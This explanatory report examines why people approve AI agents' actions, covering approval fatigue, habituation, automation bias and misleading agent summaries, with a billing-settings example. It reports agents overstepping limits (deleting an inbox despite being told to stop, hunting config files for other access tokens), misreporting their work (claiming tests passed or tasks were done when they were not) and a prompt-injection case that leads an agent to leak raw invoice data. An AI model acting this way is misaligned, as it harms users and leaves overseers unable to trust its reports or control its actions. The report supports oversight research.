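# Human approval of AI agents' actions: why reviewers approve misleading summaries, and how to show them what will change

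## What an approval step does and how it can fail

An approval step makes an AI agent's action wait until a person allows or refuses it. An agent here means a language model connected to ordinary software that lets it call tools, so it can edit files, run commands, send messages or make payments, which a plain chatbot cannot do. Michael and Roesner (2026) define agents similarly in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. Of the five commercial agents they tried in May and June 2026, four at least sometimes asked the user before acting.

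The reviewer is the person who answers the approval request, and may be a programmer or someone whose assistant is booking a ride to the airport. Reviewers make the final decision on anything hard to undo, which should make the agent's work safer, but they approve many requests without reading them. When they do read a request, the text may be the agent's own description of what it is about to do, and that description can be wrong.

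An approval step has to be enforced by software outside the model, which holds the tool call until an answer arrives, because an agent can ignore an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it did not stop when she told it to.

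### Where approval steps occur

The most familiar approval step is a prompt for each command. In Manual mode, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. This used to be the norm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14 new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would start in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. In auto mode, a second model checks the actions and blocks risky ones. The user steps in when the agent asks directly for approval, or when the second model has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

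An agent can also present a plan before it starts, so that one answer covers many steps. People seem to review plans more carefully than single requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because people often reject a plan just to get a better one, and most single requests are probably routine. Still, a gap this wide suggests that the form of a request affects how carefully people review it.

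Some teams let the agent finish, then review the result. In programming, this usually means reviewing a pull request, a set of proposed edits that a colleague reads before anyone merges it into the shared code. One Adobe team runs Claude Code in auto mode and has its engineers review finished pull requests. The reviewer approves only the merge, and any commands the agent ran before then have already taken effect, so a team that relies on this kind of review needs some other protection while the agent is working.

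Outside programming, an approval request more often concerns a single purchase, message or deletion, and nobody can expect the reviewer to know the tool's technical name. Yan simulated a day of such requests, in which an assistant handled an inbox, arranged an airport trip and proposed things like a $25 lounge pass.

Even a single company's products can apply approval steps inconsistently. Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every action that fell under a permission setting, but its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, opened Gmail without letting the user approve or deny it. Anthropic's Claude chatbot once created an email draft without requesting approval, although it was set to "Needs approval".

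### A small edit to a billing service

Suppose a billing service stops waiting for slow requests after 10 seconds, and someone asks an agent to raise that timeout to 30. The agent makes three edits to the settings file and asks for approval with the summary "Raised the timeout and tidied the settings file."

| Setting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Log level | debug | info |
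| Storage access | private | public |

The user wanted only the first edit. The second makes the service's logs less detailed, which is probably harmless. The third makes the billing service's stored files public, and these may well include invoices. The agent made the two extra edits by mistake, not because of an attack.

Something close to this has happened in practice. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a cloud role that grants full administrative control of the account. An automated check caught the mismatch before the change went through.

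### From proposal to execution

An approval step has five stages: the agent proposes an action, the action is described, a screen displays the description, the reviewer decides, and the software executes the action if the reviewer approves. Being careful at a later stage does not reliably fix a mistake made at an earlier one.

The proposal is a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its inputs. It can be wrong in itself, as the storage edit is, or it can look harmless alone but do harm because of what came before it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the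 auditor. The user permits the tool and approves of the recipient, and the file name doesn't indicate that the file contains raw rows. Only the file's history shows that sending it breaks the user's rule.

Next, the system has to describe the call in words. If a language model writes this summary, it can omit things or get them wrong. "Tidied the settings file" is defensible, if loose, as a description of the log change, but it omits the storage change. Agents also make plainly false claims. *AgentLens* (2026) found that 16 of 32 reviews of coding agents' work reported inaccurate, overstated or poorly evidenced claims about the state of the work, including claims that tests had passed when the tool output showed failures. The sample is small, but the errors concern facts a reviewer would rely on.

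The alternative is to build the description from source evidence, meaning records the model did not write, such as the user's instruction, the files before and after the change, and logs of executed calls. A deterministic diff, a list of changes that ordinary code computes from the two versions of the file, would have included all three edits to the billing settings.

A correct description doesn't help if the reviewer never sees it. A prompt that shows only the pending step hides the earlier steps that give the reviewer reason to reject the auditor's email. A complete log in time order shows too much, and the reviewer must work out which earlier steps bear on the pending one. In the billing case, the three edits might sit behind a "view file" link that a busy reviewer has no reason to click after reading the summary. Attackers can also forge approval dialogs.

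Reviewers can go wrong in two separate ways when deciding whether to approve an action. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention to requests as their number grows, and it leads reviewers to approve requests without reading them. In an August 2026 Anthropic study, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers stopped a dangerous command. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. A reviewer with automation bias may read every word of the billing summary and approve it because it sounds like the work of a competent colleague. More time on the prompt would not help that reviewer much, since the summary doesn't mention the storage setting.

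Security specialists count this kind of misplaced trust as a separate risk. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced OWASP's list of ten risks. OWASP is a nonprofit whose earlier lists many security programmes use as a baseline. The ninth entry is "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", illustrated with confident, polished explanations that misled operators into approving harmful actions. Although "exploitation" suggests an attacker, the billing summary would have the same effect on a reviewer without one.

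Execution comes last, and the action that runs may differ from the one the reviewer saw. The agent may change the inputs after the review, or another process may alter the file in the meantime. Binding is a technical guarantee that the action executed is exactly the one approved. Hossain and colleagues call for a new check whenever the inputs change after review. An approval can also stay in effect after the task it was given for. Michael and Roesner found that once a user had given Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, access to a folder, the user could not withdraw it within the app, and old sessions still had the permission when reopened. Binding would not have protected the billing service, because the software would still have made the storage public, as approved.

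### Why an agent proposes a bad action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might do something its user would not want. The first is overeagerness, where the agent pursues the user's goal by means the user would not have allowed. In one incident Anthropic logged, an agent hit a login error during a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens to use. The second is an honest mistake, where the agent assumes a resource is a test copy when other people share it, and so underestimates how far the damage from an action would spread.

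The third reason is planted instructions, which specialists call prompt injection. A web page, file or tool result that the agent reads contains text that redirects it from the user's task to someone else's, as the vendor's note did in the invoice example. Lastly, an agent may pursue aims that neither the user nor an attacker gave it, which is the usual meaning of misalignment.

The billing edit was partly overeagerness and partly a mistake, because the agent tidied up without being asked and misjudged a setting while doing so. The cause hardly matters for the immediate decision, since Anthropic points out that the defence in all four cases is to block the action, but it matters more for how the agent describes the action. An agent that has mistaken a shared database for a test copy will probably describe the deletion as clearing out test data, and so repeat the mistake in its summary. The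 agent has no bad intent, so a reviewer who looks for signs of it will find none.

### Two rates for judging a reviewer

Anyone who wants to know whether an approval step works needs two numbers. The unsafe approval rate is the share of requests that should be refused but are approved:

unsafe approval rate = bad requests approved ÷ all bad requests

The legitimate approval rate is the same fraction for harmless, wanted requests:

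legitimate approval rate = good requests approved ÷ all good requests

Hossain and colleagues report the two together because an interface can lower the first just by making reviewers reject everything. For the same reason, Yan reports both the share of unwanted actions that reviewers blocked and the share of necessary actions that went ahead. The table compares the extreme cases with results from both studies.

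| Reviewer | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% |
| Makes no errors | 0% | 100% |
| Volunteers with a conventional prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Participants who approved each action (Yan) | 40.3% | 94.1% |

A reviewer who refuses everything scores perfectly on the first rate, as does an agent that is switched off. The second rate shows the useful work that this prevents, such as changing a timeout or sending an invoice. People also tend to find ways around an approval step that refuses everything, which removes whatever protection it gave.

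The two rows of human results come from different tasks, so the gap between them means little. In Hossain and colleagues' study, 20 people each made 12 decisions using the conventional prompt, a short description of the action. They approved 66 of 120 bad requests and 110 of 120 harmless ones. Yan's 34 participants approved 96 of 238 actions that went beyond the assigned task. Some of these actions were mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed. Only seven let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling. The unsafe approval rate depends heavily on which requests the researchers count as bad, and approving the phone call counts as an error even if the participant was glad of it.

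Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is a poor single replacement when bad requests are rare. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are bad. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 990 times. A reviewer with the error rates of the volunteers in the table would stop 4 or 5 of the bad requests and approve about 908 of the 990 good ones, for a total of roughly 912 right decisions. The reviewer who approves everything therefore has much higher accuracy, even though the other reviewer stops nearly half of the bad requests.

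Both studies used a much higher share of bad requests than most reviewers will see, with half of the total in one and 7 of 18 in the other. Hossain and colleagues expect that where violations are rare, the main danger becomes habituation, which means responding less and less to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence.

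## Why people stop reading repeated requests

When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it published a study that measured how people respond to a rare bad request. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 people, who answered permission prompts as they coded. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the participant approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

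Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while the other 86.4% approved the dangerous commands. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

### How much weight the study can bear

With a sample this large, the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. The setting is a bigger concern, because testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a deleted database would not have harmed them. The vendor was also paying them to complete a coding task rather than to protect a system.

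Research on browser warnings suggests that test conditions matter a good deal. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews an experiment in which more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through a warning. In another experiment, 53% of all participants ignored a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. Developers working on their own code might therefore refuse requests more often than Anthropic's testers. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and that may have made them more careful than usual.

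Anthropic had a stake in the result because it was justifying a product change. It also gives few details about the testers. It calls them professional testers in the article but developers in the chart's caption, and doesn't say in either place how much experience they had with agents.

The drop from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall figure. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group, or whether it randomised the length of sessions or the point at which the dangerous command appeared. Without randomisation, people who click through prompts quickly may have been more common in the late group, because they reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. The refusal rate would then fall with session length even if no individual became less careful.

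Fatigue during a session can't explain most of the failures, because testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even near the start. If all 1,053 testers had refused at the early rate, about 179 would have stopped the command instead of 143, so the decline during sessions accounts for roughly 36 of the 910 misses. Some testers probably arrived already used to prompts like these. Others may not have understood the command, or may have trusted the agent or the test environment to keep them safe. The study's data can't separate these explanations.

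### What a 97% approval rate means

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Anthropic had reported 93% in March 2026. The company takes the higher number as a sign that many users click by reflex. That is plausible, but careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A reviewer who refused all of those and nothing else would still approve 99.2% of actions.

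An approval rate also doesn't show which requests people refuse. Suppose two reviewers see the same 1,000 requests, ten of them bad, and each approves 970. One refuses all ten bad requests and 20 harmless ones that looked odd. The other refuses 30 at random and most likely stops none of the bad ones. Their approval rates are identical, so telling the reviewers apart requires counting the bad requests each one approved.

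The steps users take to avoid prompts are better evidence that the prompts wear them down. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically. Most of these users had a rule broad enough to allow nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These habits also affect the 97% figure, which covers only the prompts that people still receive.

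People skip some requests because they don't have time to read them all. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the company's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. With that much to read, an employee who skims the routine output may be making a sensible choice.

Harmful approvals seem to happen outside experiments too. Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those that used manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that did damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. A model graded the harm, and the rate in ordinary sessions must be much lower because these sessions had already been flagged.

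### Why people reject more plans than prompts

It is tempting to conclude from the rejection rates, 39% for plans and 3% for single requests, that users read plans and ignore prompts. But a plan also contains more to object to. Suppose a user has a 3% chance of objecting to any one step, whether the agent asks about it separately or lists it in a plan. If the objections are independent, the chance of at least one objection to a plan of *n* steps is

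1 − 0.97ⁿ

and this reaches 39% when *n* is 16. A user who read plans and prompts with exactly the same care could produce the whole gap.

Rejecting a plan also causes little disruption because the agent hasn't started, whereas rejecting a single command halfway through a task may leave the work half-finished. Closer attention probably contributes too, since users see a plan while they are still thinking about what they want. The usage data can't show how much attention contributes, but an experiment could, by putting the same bad step in a plan for some users and in a single prompt for others.

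People who often reject plans may still not be judging them independently, since they can send a plan back over a detail while accepting the agent's whole approach to the problem. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an agent's help. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. On the analytical decisions, the specialists chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

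### Habituation

Habituation starts before a person makes any decision. The brain forms a model of a warning the first time the person sees it, then responds more weakly to later warnings that match the model. The person doesn't choose to pay less attention and may not notice doing so.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues observed this directly in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. They scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Each day, the participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed between showings, for example by turning red or zooming in.

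Activity in the visual areas of participants' brains fell as warnings recurred. Their eyes also settled on fewer points, from an average of 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to cancel the decline. Attention fell more slowly for warnings whose appearance changed. The researchers included new pictures every day as a baseline to separate habituation from the general tiredness of lying in a scanner.

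The team ran a second experiment, on people's own phones, to test whether people who look less at a warning also become less likely to obey it. They built an Android app store and asked students to download and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, a box listed the permissions the app requested. The team told the students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. The students had passed a quiz on the four permissions, and they believed that the store had no connection with the researchers.

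The 102 students who took part for long enough rejected 87% of risky apps at the start. After three weeks, those who always saw the same style of warning rejected 55%, and those who saw changing styles rejected 76%. In the group with the unchanging style, each additional warning reduced the odds of a rejection by only about 2.7%, but the average student saw 71 warnings. Compounded 71 times, that reduction would lower the rejection rate from 87% to about 50%. Recovery after a day's rest offset part of the decline.

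Someone approving an agent's commands is in a similar situation. The wording inside the box changed with every app, just as a command changes with every prompt, yet students still rejected fewer risky apps when the box's appearance stayed the same. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, while many users of coding agents see far more approval requests. Boredom and the nuisance of finding another app probably contributed to the decline, and may explain why it also occurred in the group with the changing box. They don't explain the 21-point difference between the groups, because the researchers assigned students to the groups at random.

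Habituation can also set in much faster. In a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, summarised by Vance and colleagues, participants saw the same dialog repeatedly in quick succession before its message changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. The 14% is very close to the refusal rate in Anthropic's study, but the tasks were too different for a meaningful comparison.

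### Learned acceptance

People also learn which response a type of dialog usually requires. A person can notice a dialog, recognise it as the kind where nothing works until they click "Accept", and click without reading it.

Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed twelve versions of a consent dialog, differing in wording and presentation, to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests, and buttons that made the choice sound voluntary, lowered the rate of consent. Users agreed more readily the more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, which they had presumably accepted many times before. More than half of the users took less than eight seconds, too little time to read the text.

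Similar timing has been found with other software. Sauro, in *Do Users Read License Agreements?*, examined logs from about 2,500 people installing consumer software and found that they spent a median of six seconds on the licence screen. He points out that they had no real choice, since the software wouldn't load if they declined. Accepting without reading is fairly reasonable when only one answer is useful. Reviewers can learn to treat approval prompts the same way if refusing always stops the job and approving never seems to cause trouble.

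People don't learn to ignore every browser warning. Akhawe and Felt used Chrome's and Firefox's own usage reports to analyse more than 25 million warnings that people saw during normal browsing in May and June 2013. Users continued past only 9% to 23% of warnings about malware and fraudulent sites. But when the browser warned that it couldn't confirm a site's identity, Firefox users continued past 33% of warnings and Chrome users past 70.2%.

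Accuracy probably explains part of this. Nearly all the malware and fraud warnings were correct, but an identity warning often meant only that the owner had misconfigured the site. People who had continued past many identity warnings without harm had good reason to expect the next one to be false too.

It can't explain why Chrome and Firefox differed so much on the same kind of warning. Firefox required three clicks to continue and by default remembered the user's exception for that site. Chrome required one click and asked again on every visit, so a person who used the same misconfigured site daily added a click-through to the total each day. Chrome's users may also have differed from Firefox's. But the design clearly mattered, because a later redesign of Chrome's warning nearly doubled the share of people who heeded it, which had been 31%, according to Sophos' *Google redesigns security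 warnings after 70% of Chrome users ignore them*.

The speed at which people clicked through warnings is also consistent with learning. For the most common identity error in Chrome, about half of the click-throughs came within 1.7 seconds. For two less common errors, half came within 2.2 and 2.7 seconds. People dismissed the most frequent warning fastest, which Akhawe and Felt interpret as a sign of warning fatigue. The comparison wasn't an experiment, and the most common error may also have been the easiest to recognise as harmless.

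### Rare targets

People searching for something are more likely to miss it if it rarely appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), where volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

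When targets are rare, people seem to stop searching sooner, because "nothing here" is nearly always the right answer, and to need stronger evidence before they report a target.

Professionals also miss more when what they're looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms that showed cancer to the normal workload of a hospital screening service, where cancers are rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cases. When radiologists read the same cases in a set where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

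Other experiments have found a weaker effect or none. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, and most of the effect disappeared. Many of the misses had apparently been slips, in which people answered before they had finished looking. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with harder searches, in which people still missed rare targets even though they could correct their answers. If slips also cause some bad approvals, an agent that acts as soon as a person clicks leaves no time to correct them.

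*Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (Gur and colleagues, 2003) found no significant change in readers' accuracy on chest images as the share of abnormal cases varied from 2% to 28%. Its measure of accuracy combined misses and false alarms across every threshold for calling a case abnormal. If readers became more reluctant to report an abnormality, they would miss more and raise fewer false alarms, but this measure could stay the same. The result therefore conflicts less with the mammogram study than it first appears to.

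The effect was found with pictures, so applying it to approval requests is an inference. Reading a command takes more understanding than spotting a tool, and Anthropic didn't vary how many of the prompts in its study were dangerous. The unsafe approval rate in that study was 86.4%, with one bad request per session, far higher than the 55.0% that Hossain and colleagues found when half of the requests were bad. This difference is consistent with the low-prevalence effect, but the two studies differed in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

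People can also stop paying attention when risky requests are common. In the app-store experiment, more than a third of the warnings listed a risky permission, and the students still became much less likely to reject them.

### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have had a similar problem for decades. Prescribing software interrupts a doctor when a new order might be dangerous, for instance because the patient is allergic to the drug or takes another one that interacts with it. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. A review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

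Many of those overrides were medically justified. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) found that clinicians overrode 52.6% of about 157,000 alerts. The researchers judged 53% of a sample of these overrides appropriate, ranging from 92% for allergy alerts to 12% for alerts about patients' kidney function. A hospital that looked only at its override rate couldn't have told the useless alerts from the ones doctors were wrongly dismissing. Likewise, an agent's approval rate doesn't show which prompts were unnecessary and which ones reviewers were wrong to approve.

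Clinicians seem especially likely to disregard reminders that repeat for the same patient. Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit, and accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But responses to newly introduced alerts didn't decline over time, although simple habituation would predict that they would. In this setting, the number of uninformative alerts mattered more than how long clinicians had been exposed to any particular one.

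If people stop reading repeated requests, showing fewer of them may help. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions. One hospital interrupted doctors in the same way whatever the severity. The other sorted alerts into three levels and displayed the mildest without interrupting anyone.

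Doctors at the second hospital accepted 29% of the moderately severe alerts, compared with 10% at the first. They also accepted all of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the first, but the second hospital's software didn't let doctors override those, so the moderate alerts make the fairer comparison. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways, and accepting more alerts doesn't necessarily mean that fewer patients came to harm.

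### Losing the skill to review

Even a rested reviewer with few prompts to answer has to understand them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of agents erodes the ability to do so. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. A developer who once wrote the billing service's settings file by hand might, after a year of approving an agent's edits, no longer know which lines control access to storage.

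Their position paper reports no experiment of its own, and the evidence it collects supports some steps of the argument better than others. Studies of developers who supervise coding agents describe them as distant from the code they have to review. The developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These studies are evidence of how people review now, but they don't establish that the same people used to review better, or that working with agents caused any decline.

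The paper also cites early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those participants were writing rather than checking someone else's work, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how many bad requests a person would catch. Research on other kinds of automation better supports the general idea, but there is still little direct evidence that it applies to agents.

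Mitchell and colleagues go further and propose what they call a potential feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train a model, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next model will then produce more of them, making reviewing even harder. Each step is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues offer no case in which the loop has happened.

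They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for authority to act, often in the middle of a long plan that the person has to keep in mind. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but not to expect it to fail.

Some usage data suggest that experienced users still oversee agents, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

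This counts against the idea that long use simply makes people passive, but it is weak evidence about skill. Users who approve nothing in advance can object only by interrupting, so some rise in interruptions is automatic. Many interruptions were also unrelated to safety, including the 17% that happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who kept using the product for hundreds of sessions may have been better at supervising it from the start. To test for a loss of skill, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for months, measure how many planted test requests they caught, and compare them with a similar group who kept doing part of the work themselves.

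## Why people accept a misleading summary

Inattention explains only some harmful approvals. Reviewers also approve harmful actions after reading the request carefully, because they believe an account that is wrong or incomplete, like the billing summary that left out the storage change.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes a participant who had a web-browsing agent add a pizza, garlic puffs and fries to an online cart. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant read the log and believed it, but the cart held only two. The participant was paying attention, but to the log rather than the cart, so fewer prompts or a longer rest would not have prevented the mistake.

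### How summaries mislead

An agent's summary can mislead without any intent to deceive. The table shows four ways this could happen with the billing change.

| Problem | Possible summary | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Raised the timeout to 30 seconds." | Also changed the log level and made storage public |
| Vague verb | "Tidied the settings file." | Made storage public as part of the tidying |
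| Unsupported check | "Raised the timeout. All tests pass." | Ran no tests, or ran tests that don't cover storage |
| Plan reported as done | "Backed up the file and raised the timeout." | Planned a backup but never made one |

Most of the evidence on how often these problems occur comes from the message a coding agent writes when it finishes its work. Reviewers rely on that message when they approve a merge. A summary of one pending command has much less to cover, so it may be more accurate.

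Summaries of an agent's work unavoidably omit some of its actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with the software's logs in 5,115 real coding sessions. On average, a message referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message contained four claims.

Most of these messages' omissions were probably harmless, since reviewers don't want a list of every file the agent opened. The method also counts each claim as covering at most one action, so "updated twelve files" would be counted as leaving eleven edits unmentioned. About 0.3% of all logged actions looked irreversible, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. The study doesn't report how often the messages mentioned those actions, which is what a reviewer would most want to know.

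A brief message isn't much of a warning sign either. The share of actions that messages left out was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions.

The best estimate of how often reports contain wrong statements comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They sampled 435 reports from the same public collection of sessions and checked them against the records. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim conflicted with the records or went beyond them.

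They also classified the errors in 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong after users challenged them. About 69% of the claims overstated what the work had achieved. The largest group within these, 32% of all the claims, described work as complete when part of it was missing. Another 6% misreported the result of a check, and 4% misreported what the agent had done or when.

The challenged claims behind these shares came from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which examined 20,574 sessions but counted only problems that a developer had objected to. Developers can't object to changes they don't discover, so omissions are largely missing from the breakdown. Neither study counted vague verbs, which would be hard to do because "tidied" is a fair description of many edits.

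Agents sometimes report checks they did not run. In one of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's examples, an agent reported "All tests pass" after only searching the test files. This may be uncommon, at least when the task calls for tests. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) found that two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps it could examine.

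Agents often cite a check that they did run but that doesn't support their claim. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". The pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents, agents sometimes vouched for code that had never run in its final form. An agent that edits a file after testing it can truthfully report that the tests passed, and the reviewer will assume they passed on the version awaiting approval.

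Agents also drop parts of their plans, and their reports don't always reflect this. On average, the agents in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study abandoned 27.7% of the steps they had planned. To see whether reports followed the plan or the work, the researchers reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of six action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated

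repair = C(report, plan) − C(report, log)

where C is the share of the report's sequence that also appears, in the same order, in the other record. A positive score means that the report resembles the plan more than the work.

The median score was zero, and 39% of sessions scored higher. But scores rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55, and the lengths of the three records didn't explain the rise. So a report is most likely to resemble the plan when the plan poorly matches what the agent did. The measure is too coarse to show how many reports described a planned step as done when it wasn't, because it counts any file edit as writing, even if the agent edited the wrong file.

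### Automation bias

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a definition of automation bias in which accepting a machine's output without checking it can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a reviewer approves the billing change because the summary doesn't mention storage. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's incorrect advice, as when a reviewer merges faulty code because the agent recommended it.

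*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* reports that Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review links automation bias to complacency, meaning too little monitoring of a machine, and gives attention a central role in both. Even a reviewer who reads the summary carefully may give the file too little attention, because a reviewer who finds the summary satisfactory has little reason to look further.

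Research on older kinds of automation suggests that experience with a good agent makes reviewers more likely to accept a misleading summary. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems and affects experts as well as novices. When a system was less reliable, people caught more of its failures, but still fewer than when they did the work by hand. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that in medicine the effect is strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. Most approval summaries similarly indicate that nothing is out of the ordinary.

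### The cost of checking

Accepting a summary unchecked can also be a reasonable choice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they expect to gain. In a simplified form, a reviewer checks when

c < p × d × L

Here c is the effort of checking, p is the chance that the summary hides a serious error, d is the chance that the check would reveal it, and L is the loss if the error gets through. All four are the reviewer's own estimates.

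Suppose a reviewer thinks that one summary in 200 hides a serious error, that such an error would take ten hours to repair, and that a check would certainly find it. By that estimate, each check saves an average of three minutes (600 minutes ÷ 200). The reviewer will therefore skip comparing the old and new settings files if that takes five minutes, but will read a list of the three edits if that takes ten seconds.

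A confident summary makes reviewers think an action is less likely to cause harm, even though the action is no safer. When deciding whether to check it, reviewers may also overlook most of the possible harm because it would fall on other people, such as customers whose invoices become public.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. When the maze was easy, people accepted the AI's wrong answers as often with an explanation as without one. On harder mazes, where working alone took much more effort, explanations made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. Explanations that were easier to follow helped more, and people also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were paid more for correct ones.

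*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that in a reading-comprehension task, following the AI's explanation takes about as much effort as reading the passage, so people may as well trust the answer or do the task themselves.

This is a plausible way to reconcile the results, but mazes suit it unusually well because anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it hits a wall. A reviewer can't check a summary like "Tidied the settings file" that way.

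### Checking the wrong thing

People who try to check often fail anyway. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied tests but contained a defect. The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functionality.

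The table shows how far participants got on the 71 tasks with a hidden defect and a usable result.

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

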